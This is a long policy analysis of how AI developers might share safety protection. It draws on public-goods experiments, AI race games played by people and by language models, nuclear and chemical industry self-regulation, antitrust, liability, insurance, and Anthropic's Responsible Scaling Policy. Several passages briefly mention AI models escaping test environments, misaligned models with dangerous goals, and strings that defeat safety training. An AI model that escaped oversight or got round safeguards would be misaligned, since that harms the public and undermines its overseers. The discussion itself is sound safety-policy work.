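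| Price of private protection | Points left after buying it | Points left if all four share the public cost equally |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 60 |
| 70 | 30 | 60 |
| 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 | 60 |
| 40 | 60 | 60 |

When private protection cost 80 points, 80% of the players solved the problem together. When it cost 40, no more than sharing, 99% solved it alone. At prices in between, many players bought private protection although sharing would have left them with more points. On average, groups switched to the shared dam only when private protection cost about 70% more than an equal share of the dam. Across all five prices, a group could have saved an average of 45 points by coordinating, more than a quarter of the shared dam's cost. The waste was greatest at the middle prices, where some members paid for the shared dam while others built their own.

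Sharing was so fragile because each player who left raised the price for the rest. If one of the four buys private protection, the other three must pay about 53 points each to share. That is still less than private protection when it costs 80, but when it costs 50, they would all do better to leave too. If two leave, the remaining two must pay 80 each, so sharing no longer saves them anything at any of the five prices. A player who expected even one or two others to leave could therefore reasonably pay extra for certainty.

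A player who filled her private pool and then stopped was doing what the sufficiency claim permits. When filling that pool cost 80 points, she had only 20 left, too few for her equal share of the village dam, which was 40. Protecting her own house first left her unable to do her part for the village, so in practice the priority claim came to much the same thing as the sufficiency claim. At a price of 50, she could have afforded both, but she no longer had any financial reason to contribute to the dam. A developer whose own safety work uses up its whole safety budget is in the same position as the player at 80, while one with staff to spare afterwards is in the same position as the player at 50.

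Players who bought private protection were not necessarily selfish. After the game, Gross and De Dreu measured how much each player would sacrifice to help a stranger. The more generous players paid somewhat more into the public pool and kept less for themselves, but generosity did not correlate with buying private protection. Players who had contributed less than their share were also about as likely as the others to switch to private protection when it became cheaper. Some players may have feared exploitation, some may have feared that the group would fail, and some may have liked being independent, but Gross and De Dreu acknowledge that their design cannot separate these motives. Outsiders should be similarly cautious about inferring from a developer's focus on its own models that it doesn't care about the public.

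In a second experiment, players could punish one another after each round. Punishers gave up one point for every three they took from a target. Punishment made groups somewhat more likely to protect themselves together, but it didn't reduce free riding. Players who gave more than their share to the public pool mainly punished those who were building private protection, and those players punished them back. Groups with punishment ended up poorer than groups without it. Developers that publicly attack a rival for staying out of a common standard might start a similar feud, especially if the rival believes it is acting responsibly by working on the safety of its own models.

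### When only some can protect themselves

All of those players had equal resources. *Self-reliance crowds out group cooperation and increases wealth inequality* (Gross, Veistola and colleagues, 2020) compared groups of four with equal and unequal resources. In 25 groups, each member had 90 points a round. In another 25, two members had 120 points and two had 60. Shared protection cost a group 180 points. Private protection was unavailable in some rounds and cost 75, 65, 55 or 45 points in others.

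When private protection was unavailable, 78% of the groups paid for shared protection, and inequality made no significant difference. When private protection cost 45, none of the equal groups paid for shared protection, and 93% of their members protected themselves. They wasted little, since each member's equal share of the cost of shared protection was also 45.

In the unequal groups, buying private protection could do much more damage. When it cost 75 points, only the richer two members could afford it, and the poorer two had just 120 points between them, too few to pay for shared protection. If the richer two bought their own protection, they kept 45 points each and the poorer two lost everything they had saved. If the richer members had instead paid 60 each for shared protection and the poorer members 30 each, everyone would have kept more, with 60 points left for each richer member and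 30 for each poorer one.

Richer members often contributed nothing to shared protection. Poorer members put most of their points into it and ran the highest risk of losing the rest. Richer members also tended to withdraw their support when poorer members contributed too little, and the poorer members then contributed more. Gross and colleagues suspect that some richer members used private protection as a threat. A leading developer could similarly threaten to leave a joint testing programme unless smaller companies covered more of its cost.

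Some players did more than the sufficiency claim requires. Even when private protection cost only 45 points, 26% of the unequal groups paid for shared protection, with contributions from richer members who didn't need it. Their contributions depended largely on how much they valued other people's welfare, so the poorer members' safety depended on who else was in their group.

After each block of ten rounds, the players voted on whether to let an outsider decide for the group. Of the poorer members, 51% voted for this, compared with 37% of the richer ones, and groups handed over the decision 30% of the time. The outsiders generally preferred shared protection and would have considerably narrowed the gap between rich and poor. If developers behave similarly, those most able to protect themselves will be the least willing to accept a common regulator.

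### When nobody knows how much is enough

The players in the games above knew exactly how much protection they needed. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) varied what players knew about a threshold beyond which everyone would suffer a loss. Groups that knew the threshold almost always avoided crossing it, even when they were uncertain how large the loss would be. When the threshold itself was uncertain, cooperation collapsed.

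The €40 game can illustrate why. Suppose five players have paid €20 each, and missing the target brings a 90% chance of losing all remaining money. If the target is certain to be €120, the sixth player keeps €20 by paying €20, and can expect to keep only €4 if he pays nothing. Suppose instead that the target is equally likely to be any value in an invented range from €60 to €180. If he pays €20, the fund has a 50% chance of reaching the target, and he can expect to keep €11. If he pays nothing, that chance falls only to one in three, and he can expect to keep €16. He therefore does better by paying nothing, but if all six players pay nothing, each can expect to keep only €4.

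*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) reports that later experiments have mostly confirmed the result, although an uncertain threshold still produces more cooperation than no threshold. AI developers face an uncertain threshold, because nobody knows how much testing or security would prevent a catastrophe. But they may be able to set themselves a known target. If a standard takes effect once four of five companies join, each company knows how many partners it needs, even if nobody knows how much danger the standard removes.

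The players in Gross and De Dreu's study could see when their own dams were finished, but a developer cannot tell when its own model is secure, for the reasons Häggström gave about testing. A developer that acts on the sufficiency claim may therefore stop contributing to shared protection before its own model is secure.

### Races with human and AI players

Recent experiments on AI races test whether people take precautions of their own while a rival is trying to overtake them. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), online participants played in pairs as competing companies. Each round, a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. When it ended, the player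 in front won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

A winner could still lose all her earnings from the race. The probability of this was the share of rounds in which she had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. At the 90% maximum, two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each, and two who always chose Unsafe could expect 6.8 each. A player who always chose Safe against a rival who always chose Unsafe could expect 5.4, so always choosing Unsafe as well would raise her expected score by only 1.4 points.

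Players nevertheless chose Unsafe often, in 64% of decisions at the 10% maximum and in about 56% at both 60% and 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would choose more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that players' attitudes to risk would help explain their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

The researchers then looked for other patterns. In their main analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly twice as high if the rival had just chosen it. Players who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead. But in the type of regression they had planned before the experiment, the rival's last move raised the odds by only about a third, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. It is therefore plausible that players copy their rivals' risks, but this needs a test designed for it.

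A setback in this game hurts only the winner, so the experiment doesn't measure willingness to protect the public. It is still relevant to the sufficiency claim, because if people become less careful when their rivals do, as Kunreuther and Heal's airline model predicts for firms, a developer that takes no interest in its rivals' conduct may find it harder to maintain its own precautions.

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), seven AI models played the same race. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%, compared with 56% for the human players. It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Another model the researchers tested, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. These results are weak evidence of how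 a company would treat its duties to shared protection.

### Players and companies

Players in all these experiments had little money at stake. A full set of ten rounds in Gross and De Dreu's game paid at most €8, and players in the 2020 experiment earned €11.60 on average. Many of the participants at the Leiden University laboratory were probably students. They answered only for themselves, whereas a company's managers answer to owners and employees, have lawyers and can sign contracts. Managers may be better at reaching agreements than four strangers at separate computers, but they have far more to gain by breaking them.

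The most important difference is that a dam around one house fully protects its owner and no one else, while securing an AI model protects outsiders from that model but doesn't protect its developer from a catastrophe that a rival causes. A developer that works only on its own system therefore does more for other people than a player who builds a private dam. It also has less reason to stop there, because it is still in danger. For the same reason, a rich developer cannot safely leave a poor one unprotected, whereas the richer players could.

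A closer experiment would give each of four players a dam that would flood the whole village if it burst. Players could reinforce their own dams or pay for repairs to all four. If those with sound dams stopped paying for shared repairs while other dams still leaked, they would be acting on the sufficiency claim and putting both themselves and their neighbours at risk.

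## Industry safety bodies and liability rules

In 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and every American utility that ran a reactor lost some of the public's trust. An accident at one company's plant could harm them all, so the utilities set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Chemical companies had their own crisis after a disastrous leak at Bhopal in India in 1984, but for years their common safety programme had no outside checks.

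### Peer inspection in nuclear power

*Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) gives one of the fullest short accounts of the nuclear institute. The commission was investigating the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig and asked whether oil companies could copy the institute. It drew on Joseph Rees's 1994 book about the nuclear industry, *Hostages of Each Other*. In Rees's account, each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself" before Three Mile Island, and the utilities then united against the threat from their own unsafe members. An accident at a badly run plant could ruin a well-run company too, through its effect on public opinion and regulation. In Kunreuther and Heal's airline model, one company's poor safety also harms others, but the damage spreads through transferred luggage.

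The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. Its board consists mainly of their chief executives, and it inspects every American nuclear plant about every two years. As the commission described it, an inspection went as follows:

1. INPO assembles a team of about 20. A third are its own inspectors, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that one inspection.
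2. The team studies the plant's data for two weeks, spends two weeks on site, and takes another week or two to write and review its findings.
3. The utility states how it will correct each problem, and INPO can arrange help from other plants.
4. INPO passes useful lessons to the whole industry with the plant's name removed.

Each plant also gets a grade from 1, the best, to 5. At a yearly conference, INPO's president takes the chief executives into a private room and tells them every plant's grade. A chief executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it in that meeting. A 5 means a shutdown, and no plant had received a 5 since the late 1980s. Only the plants with a 1 are announced at the dinner for all guests.

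This arrangement makes the person who controls each plant's budget personally concerned with its safety. Michael Morris was chairman of a power company that owned a nuclear station and dozens of other plants. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), he said he always knew what was happening at his two nuclear units but knew less about two of his coal-fired ones.

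Poor grades also raise a utility's insurance premiums. The utilities own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage at their own sites and charges less for plants with good grades. No utility had tried to leave INPO. One that did would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably lose its cover.

INPO showed both its influence and its limits at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. From 1984 onwards, its inspectors reported serious problems there, including staff asleep on the job. INPO was not satisfied with the company's response and kept pressing, but the plant closed only when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered it to shut down. When the company submitted a plan to reopen the plant, a panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

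The nuclear industry has far fewer emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s, and *Changing Business as Usual* gives INPO part of the credit. It is hard to tell how much INPO contributed, because every utility joined, leaving no non-members to compare, and because federal regulation and the profits from a reliable plant also encouraged improvement. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised some inspections as too lenient and asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. Outsiders can't easily check these concerns because INPO keeps its reports private.

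INPO reports in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) that emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows. It also reports that the industry is finding it hard to meet its goal of halving serious events from their 2021 level.

According to the same account, INPO has 22 members and a budget of about $110 million, or $5 million per member on average. It expected utilities to lend it about 650 people for short assignments in 2025, roughly 30 from each member. These people see how other plants solve problems they also face at home, so some of the time they spend on other companies' safety also improves their own. INPO and the NRC both consider each operator solely responsible for the safe operation of its own plants. The utilities thus accept something close to the priority claim but reject the sufficiency claim.

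### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, began in Canada in 1985. The American trade association adopted it in 1989 because the public thought badly of the industry, according to Lenox's *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (2004). Jennifer Nash surveyed codes of this kind and found that trade associations had imposed them only in industries that the public or the government distrusted. She also noted that companies could get many of an association's benefits, such as its lobbying, without joining.

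In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked by comparing how members' and non-members' environmental performance changed. Lenox described the research to Duke's student newspaper, the Duke Chronicle, in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The sample covered 1,500 chemical companies, and the comparison allowed for plant size and product type. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and may have improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that opportunism can overcome even a powerful industry body's pressure to conform, and that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

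Lenox later described three problems that such programmes face:

- **Free riding.** A company stays out and benefits from the reputation that others pay to improve.
- **Adverse selection.** Companies with poor records join because they have the most to gain from looking responsible.
- **Moral hazard.** A company joins, gains the reputation, and then makes less effort.

If companies with poor records were more likely to join, members' slow improvement might be due more to which companies joined than to the programme's effect. The study is therefore stronger evidence that membership was a poor sign of progress than that the programme made members worse.

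*Changing Business as Usual* gives a more favourable account of Responsible Care, based on a different analysis. It credits the programme's success to executives of leading companies, who used industry meetings to press others to follow the code. Chief executives also press one another at INPO's meetings, but by then inspectors have told them which plants are failing. Until 2002, Responsible Care had neither outside certification nor penalties for poor performance, so an executive could urge a rival to do better without knowing how badly it was doing.

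The American programme later added compulsory compliance and audits. Nick Basta, a columnist for a trade magazine, called this remarkable for a programme that may have begun as a way to head off regulation. Certification addresses part of the problem that King and Lenox identified, because a company can no longer just declare that it follows the code. But King and Lenox studied the earlier period, so their results can't show whether certified members went on to pollute less.

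An outside check is also of little use if it measures the wrong thing. BP, the company in charge of the Deepwater Horizon well, reported that injuries and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999. In the same period, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. Investigators found that BP had measured and rewarded personal safety, such as avoiding falls and sprains, and paid too little attention to the equipment and procedures that prevent explosions. An AI developer could make the same mistake by reporting how often its model refuses dangerous questions while neglecting to check whether the model could escape its test environment.

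*Changing Business as Usual* describes two other voluntary schemes that failed when they replaced a regulator instead of assisting one. In 2004, the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed". American electric utilities wrote a voluntary plan for managing coal ash, and the Environmental Protection Agency held back from regulating it. In 2008, a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the waste.

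### The Frontier Model Forum

The nearest equivalent among AI developers is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Felstead also listed Amazon and Meta as members in 2025, but not xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The Forum publishes technical guidance on testing and safeguards, and runs a fund for independent safety research. The fund started with a little over $10 million, less than a tenth of what INPO spends in a year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share safety information, though Felstead found very few public details of how the sharing works.

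The Forum has not announced any inspections, grades or penalties. In that respect it resembles Responsible Care before 2002 more than INPO, and a company's membership is weak evidence about the safety of its models. Sharing information can still be valuable without inspections. If one developer warns the others that a certain string of text defeats its safety training, they can check the warning by trying similar strings on their own models. But they can't test a rival's assurance that it has adequate safeguards.

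AI developers could fairly easily copy several features of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). There are fewer AI developers than there were nuclear utilities, so their chief executives could all meet in one room. Inspectors on loan from other companies would understand the technology better than most government staff. INPO also matches industry salaries to keep its own experts. An industry body could share lessons from one company's near miss with every member without naming the company, although with only six members, the others might guess which one it was.

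Inspections would have to be timed differently for AI, because a reactor stays much the same for years, while a developer can finish and release a new model between two of INPO's visits. INPO found that visits every two years were not enough even for reactors, and in 2014 it added continuous monitoring of each plant's data to catch a decline before the next inspection. An AI inspectorate would need similar monitoring, with access to models that a developer uses internally but has not released.

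Commercial rivalry is a greater obstacle. Most utilities did not compete for one another's customers when they founded INPO, whereas an engineer from OpenAI who inspected Anthropic would see methods that her employer could use. INPO's record gives some reason for optimism, because its members kept sharing information after deregulation put some of them in competition. Members are not allowed to use what they learn for competitive advantage. AI developers could adopt that rule and also draw inspectors mainly from independent testing groups, or bar inspectors from working on competing models for a time.

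Oil companies had even more trouble adopting the model. Their operations move between sites, use many designs and rely on many contractors. The commission recommended an independent safety institute and warned against putting it under the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for the industry. INPO does no lobbying or publicity for nuclear power. Five years later, the National Academies' *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* (2016) still urged the industry to create an independent body with no advocacy role.

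Within three months of the explosion, four of the largest of these companies had founded a joint company to cap blown-out wells and committed $1 billion to it. Other operators could join or pay for access. Rivals may find it easier to buy emergency equipment together than to let one another inspect their work. For AI developers, the equivalent might be a joint team that helps any company contain an escaped model or withdraw a dangerous one. Such a team could weaken over time, however. An earlier spill-response company, set up by the industry after the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill, lost its research funding as memories of the accident faded.

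The most important difference from nuclear power is that AI has no comparable regulator. In the United States, a utility needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to run a reactor, and the commission can shut the plant. If an AI inspectorate gave a model the lowest grade and the developer released it anyway, the inspectorate could only complain or expel the company. Its grades would have more effect if customers, insurers or a regulator agreed to act on them.

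### Competition law

Antitrust law also deters developers from working together. Felstead identifies four ways joint safety work could look unlawful: it might restrict output, fix prices, divide up a market, or reveal commercially sensitive information. Fear of a lawsuit can stop a project even when the companies would win. In 2024 Anthropic asked federal regulators to explain what safety coordination the law allows. The two federal antitrust agencies had published joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors, but withdrew them that year.

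The antitrust risk varies greatly between measures. A warning about a security flaw contains no information about prices or customers. A shared test reveals somewhat more, because the results may show how advanced an unreleased model is. A coordinated pause carries the most risk because it restricts output. Competition law is therefore a reasonable excuse for hesitating to join a pause, but a weak one for withholding a warning. The Forum's information-sharing agreement and the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models suggest that companies can cooperate in ways their lawyers will accept.

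Nuclear utilities found it easier to cooperate on safety than oil companies did. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* points out that antitrust concerns are less of a problem for regulated utilities. AI developers are closer to the oil companies, since they compete with each other for the same customers.

Felstead proposes two kinds of remedy. Congress could create a safe harbour (a rule that protects specified conduct from legal challenge) modelled on existing laws about information sharing and joint research. Under a 1984 law, for example, companies that notify the government of a joint research venture face ordinary rather than triple damages if a court later finds that the venture broke antitrust law. Regulators could also issue guidance, which would be quicker but would give companies less certainty.

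Any safe harbour needs limits. Suppose five leading developers agree on a safety test that costs $50 million to run. The test may be necessary, but it would also keep out a start-up that has only $40 million. A safe harbour could require the companies to publish the standard, admit newcomers on equal terms, and let a regulator attend their meetings. It could protect discussions of tests and incidents but not of prices or customers. Release dates are harder to classify, because developers can't coordinate a pause without discussing them. Congress could allow such a pause only after a model fails a stated test, and only for a fixed period.

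### What the law requires of a developer

Most of a developer's legal duties concern its own models. Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that ordinary negligence is the only tort, or civil wrong, that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. A plaintiff must generally show that the developer owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused her injury. Negligence covers more than finished products, so a developer might be liable if it let thieves copy a model's weights, or if an internal experiment escaped and did damage elsewhere.

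Suppose one developer finds a flaw, repairs its own model and tells nobody, and someone then uses a rival's model with the same flaw to attack a hospital. The patients may be able to sue the rival, but they would normally have no claim against the first developer, because the common law seldom makes people liable for failing to protect strangers from somebody else's conduct. Here the law comes close to the sufficiency claim. The silence may still have been morally wrong, since the common law also leaves many failures to rescue unpunished.

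Negligence law can indirectly raise standards across an industry. Courts deciding whether a company took reasonable care often consider what similar companies do, so a developer that adopts and publishes a good precaution makes it harder for rivals to defend going without it. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could strengthen this effect with extra damages for the company and personal liability for its directors. These could apply when a developer wrongfully caused a catastrophe that it would plausibly have prevented by taking a precaution a comparable developer used. Developers would then need to keep track of their rivals' safety methods.

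Liability can also punish openness, which is a serious drawback. A developer that investigates a near miss and writes a frank report creates evidence for future plaintiffs, while one that never investigates may have nothing to hand over. INPO deals with this problem partly by asking members to keep its documents out of lawsuits. Ramakrishnan instead proposes extra damages for developers that fail to look for and disclose harmful incidents, or fail to hire independent evaluators. But he doubts that any such reform would fully solve the problem. In 2024 he argued for regulating AI mainly through tort law because dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. He now thinks they are appearing, and that developers should face legally required safety checks before any harm occurs.

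Some laws require AI developers to report incidents, which is one way to reduce shared risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report certain incidents, and New York has enacted similar requirements. In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A developer still has these duties after repairing its own model.

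The reports go to public authorities, however, not directly to rivals. If an agency takes three months to tell other developers about a shared flaw, their models stay exposed until then unless the reporting developer warns them itself. The laws would do more for shared protection if agencies quickly passed on technical lessons with the company's name removed, as INPO does. Developers would also report more freely if plaintiffs couldn't use a prompt report as evidence of fault, though the law would have to leave plaintiffs other ways to prove their case.

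### Making developers pay for one another's disasters

A company can't pay more in damages than it has. Beyond that point, victims bear the loss and liability gives the company no further reason to take care. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer facing ruin may take even greater risks, hoping to earn enough to survive a lawsuit.

American nuclear law partly solves this problem by making operators pay for one another's accidents. According to the NRC, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires $500 million of private liability insurance for a large reactor. If an accident costs more, the operators of all 95 participating reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16.3 billion. A company with ten reactors could therefore owe $1.66 billion for an accident at a rival's plant, so each operator has a stake in its rivals' safety. The Act also protects the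 industry from the largest losses by capping liability at that total, beyond which Congress decides whether to provide more.

Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* proposes a similar system for AI, called shared residual liability. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would pay the rest, each in proportion to the risk it posed. Friedman took the idea from the state associations that pay policyholders when an insurer fails.

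The four developers in the earlier example had risks of 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. Suppose the riskiest causes $200 billion of damage and can pay only $50 billion. The other three divide the remaining $150 billion in the ratio 1:2:5, so they owe $18.75 billion, $37.5 billion and $93.75 billion. If the riskiest developer cut its risk from 10% to 9%, the safest developer's expected liability would fall by $187.5 million. The safest developer therefore has a financial reason to send engineers to help the riskiest, or to object when the riskiest cuts its testing time. Friedman expects developers to respond by monitoring one another, sharing safety methods and perhaps insuring one another.

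Friedman suggests estimating risk from measures such as computing power and revenue, which reflect a company's size more than how careful it is. A large, careful developer might then pay more than a small, reckless one, and could not lower its share by improving its safeguards. Independent grades like INPO's would give better incentives, but someone would first have to create them.

Sharing liability could also bankrupt careful companies. If the 5% developer in the example had only $60 billion, it would go bankrupt too, and the other two would owe another $33.75 billion. A cap would prevent this but leave more of the loss with the victims. Even the whole industry could not pay for the worst disasters. Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, about a thousand times as much as the nuclear industry's entire fund. Lawsuits would also be impossible after a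 catastrophe that killed nearly everyone.

Shared liability could also make accidents harder to investigate. A developer's rivals may now be willing to help investigators find out what went wrong, but if they had to share the damages, they would all save money by denying that the developer was at fault. Ramakrishnan already worries that victims will struggle to find expert witnesses with no ties to the industry, and shared liability could make the search harder. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by making developers liable without proof of fault, as nuclear operators are.

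Shared liability could also be unfair to a company that has no power over its rivals. The safest developer might warn the riskiest and offer it staff, get no answer, and still owe $18.75 billion. Nuclear utilities accept this kind of liability, but in their industry INPO can demand changes and the NRC can close a plant. AI developers would have a stronger case for refusing it until they had similar powers. Reducing the share owed by any company that had reported the danger to a regulator in time would partly address the unfairness.

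### Insurance that inspects

Mutual insurance would collect money before a disaster instead of after it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurance reduces harm. Insurance always creates some moral hazard, because an insured company bears less of its own losses and so has less reason to be careful. An insurer can counteract this by inspecting customers, setting conditions, charging risky companies more and paying for safety research. Insurance makes people safer only when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

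Suppose two developers each buy $20 billion of insurance cover. The insurer puts the yearly chance of a full claim at 2% for the first and 0.5% for the second, so premiums that just cover expected losses are $400 million and $100 million. If the first developer can halve its risk for $150 million a year, its premium falls by $200 million and it saves $50 million a year. If both companies instead pay the average premium of $250 million, the same safety improvement lowers each premium by only $100 million. The first developer then has no financial reason to make the improvement, even though the companies' combined savings would exceed its cost.

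Trout thinks a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by a few major developers, would do most to reduce catastrophic AI risk. To win customers, competing insurers may charge too little or ask too few questions. A mutual would also have a reason to fund safety research that no developer would pay for alone, since the mutual would save money whenever any member adopted the results. He expects governments would have to require this insurance, because developers are unlikely to arrange it themselves. The law should also forbid a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer it owns alone. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, but he says it did not fund the research.

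Pricing the insurance is a serious practical problem because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. Nuclear insurers can use decades of operating data and INPO's grades. Trout also considers the objections that insurers might lobby against the public interest and that compulsory insurance might crowd out direct regulation. The banking and coal-ash cases make the second objection credible.

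A mutual would also represent its members' interests better than those of the people they endanger. If its policies paid out at most $20 billion, it would lose no more from a $1 trillion disaster than from a $20 billion one, so its members might vote for inspections that guarded mainly against the smaller accident. A regulator would therefore have to set safety requirements for the larger risks and check that the mutual's inspectors enforced them.

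## What developers' safety policies promise, and why

AI developers have written for themselves most of the detailed rules on when they may train or release a dangerous model. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, in September 2023. When the company rewrote the policy in February 2026, it argued that some promises about its own models should depend on what its rivals do.

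### The earlier promise and its exception

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) repeated the company's 2023 promise not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures kept the risk below acceptable levels. If a model crossed a capability threshold, such as giving real help to people trying to make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to strengthen its safeguards or hold the model back.

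Anthropic included an exception to this promise in a footnote to the 2024 and 2025 versions of its policy. It said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so seriously endangered the world, because Anthropic's own addition to the danger would then be small. If it did so, it would also have to acknowledge how much risk AI systems posed, including its own, and press the United States government to regulate them.

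Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) made the company's promises depend much more on its rivals. In it, Anthropic said it had previously promised to reduce its own models' risk to acceptable levels whether or not other developers did the same. That description omits the footnote that allowed a rival's conduct to release Anthropic from a promise that otherwise bound it. Since 2026, Anthropic's strictest promises have bound it only if its rivals' position or conduct meets certain conditions.

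### The collective-action argument

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 but kept its argument for the change. In version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it runs roughly as follows:

1. The level of catastrophic risk depends on many developers, and what matters to society is the total.
2. If one developer pauses to build safeguards while others continue without strong ones, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.
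3. The developer that paused also loses its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public.
4. A promise to pause whatever rivals do could therefore make the world less safe.

Anthropic granted that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore separated its own plans, which it expects to achieve whatever its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It promises to promote the recommendations by setting an example, working on unsolved technical problems and lobbying. It wants outside bodies to eventually decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether their arguments are good enough.

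Even some of Anthropic's own plans are goals rather than binding commitments. The company publishes them in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and reports on its progress. One goal was to find ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Public goals like this can put useful pressure on a company, although Anthropic both set this one and judged whether it had been met.

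### What one row of the policy requires

The policy's central table lists four dangerous capabilities. The last is the ability to automate research in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security. For now, Anthropic applies this category only to research on AI.

A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. It also crosses the threshold if AI progress accelerates dramatically, meaning that capabilities advance at least twice as fast as they would have without much help from AI, automation is plausibly a large part of the reason, and further acceleration seems likely. If developers' methods and computing power together normally improved ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold improvement, because two years' progress would fit into one.

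Anthropic's own plan for this row has five parts:

- Run ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers.
- Keep central logs of all critical AI development, and use AI to search them for security threats, misconduct by people or models, and training that conflicts with the published principles for its models.
- Test its models systematically for dangerous tendencies, partly by examining their internal workings.
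- Become better than its bug bounty participants at finding ways around its safeguards.
- Publish the findings in regular Risk Reports, with at least one independent outside reviewer.

The recommendation for the industry is that a developer should make a strong argument for each of three conclusions:

- No user, even one backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the developer's products or stealing its weights.
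- Malicious insiders get no significant help in causing one either, even if they have the highest level of access. The developer's controls should bind its chief executive too.
- The models have not acquired dangerous goals in training, or are for some other reason unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own.

The company plan consists mostly of activities rather than the results listed in the recommendation, so Anthropic could complete all five activities and still be unable to show any of the three results. Anthropic says it broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risk but cannot alone guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

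The gap is narrower elsewhere in the table. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommendations on the dangers that arise first, which are models that help people with basic training make known types of weapon and misaligned models in high-stakes settings. For novel chemical and biological weapons, it promises to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use, but does not say it expects to meet its recommendation.

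### Promises that depend on rivals

An appendix to version 3.4 contains three competitor-contingent commitments. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that have crossed the automated-research threshold.

| Situation | Evidence that Anthropic needs | What Anthropic must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed until it can or until it no longer has a significant lead |
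| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
| One competitor has a better safeguard | It has strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that it could adopt an equivalent at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it, but not necessarily delay |

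These commitments don't cover the case in which a promise to stop would matter most. Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model, three rivals are a few weeks behind, and one of them is careless. The first commitment doesn't apply because Anthropic lacks a significant lead, and the second doesn't apply because one rival lacks strong safety measures. The third never requires a delay, so Anthropic may choose to wait but has not promised to.

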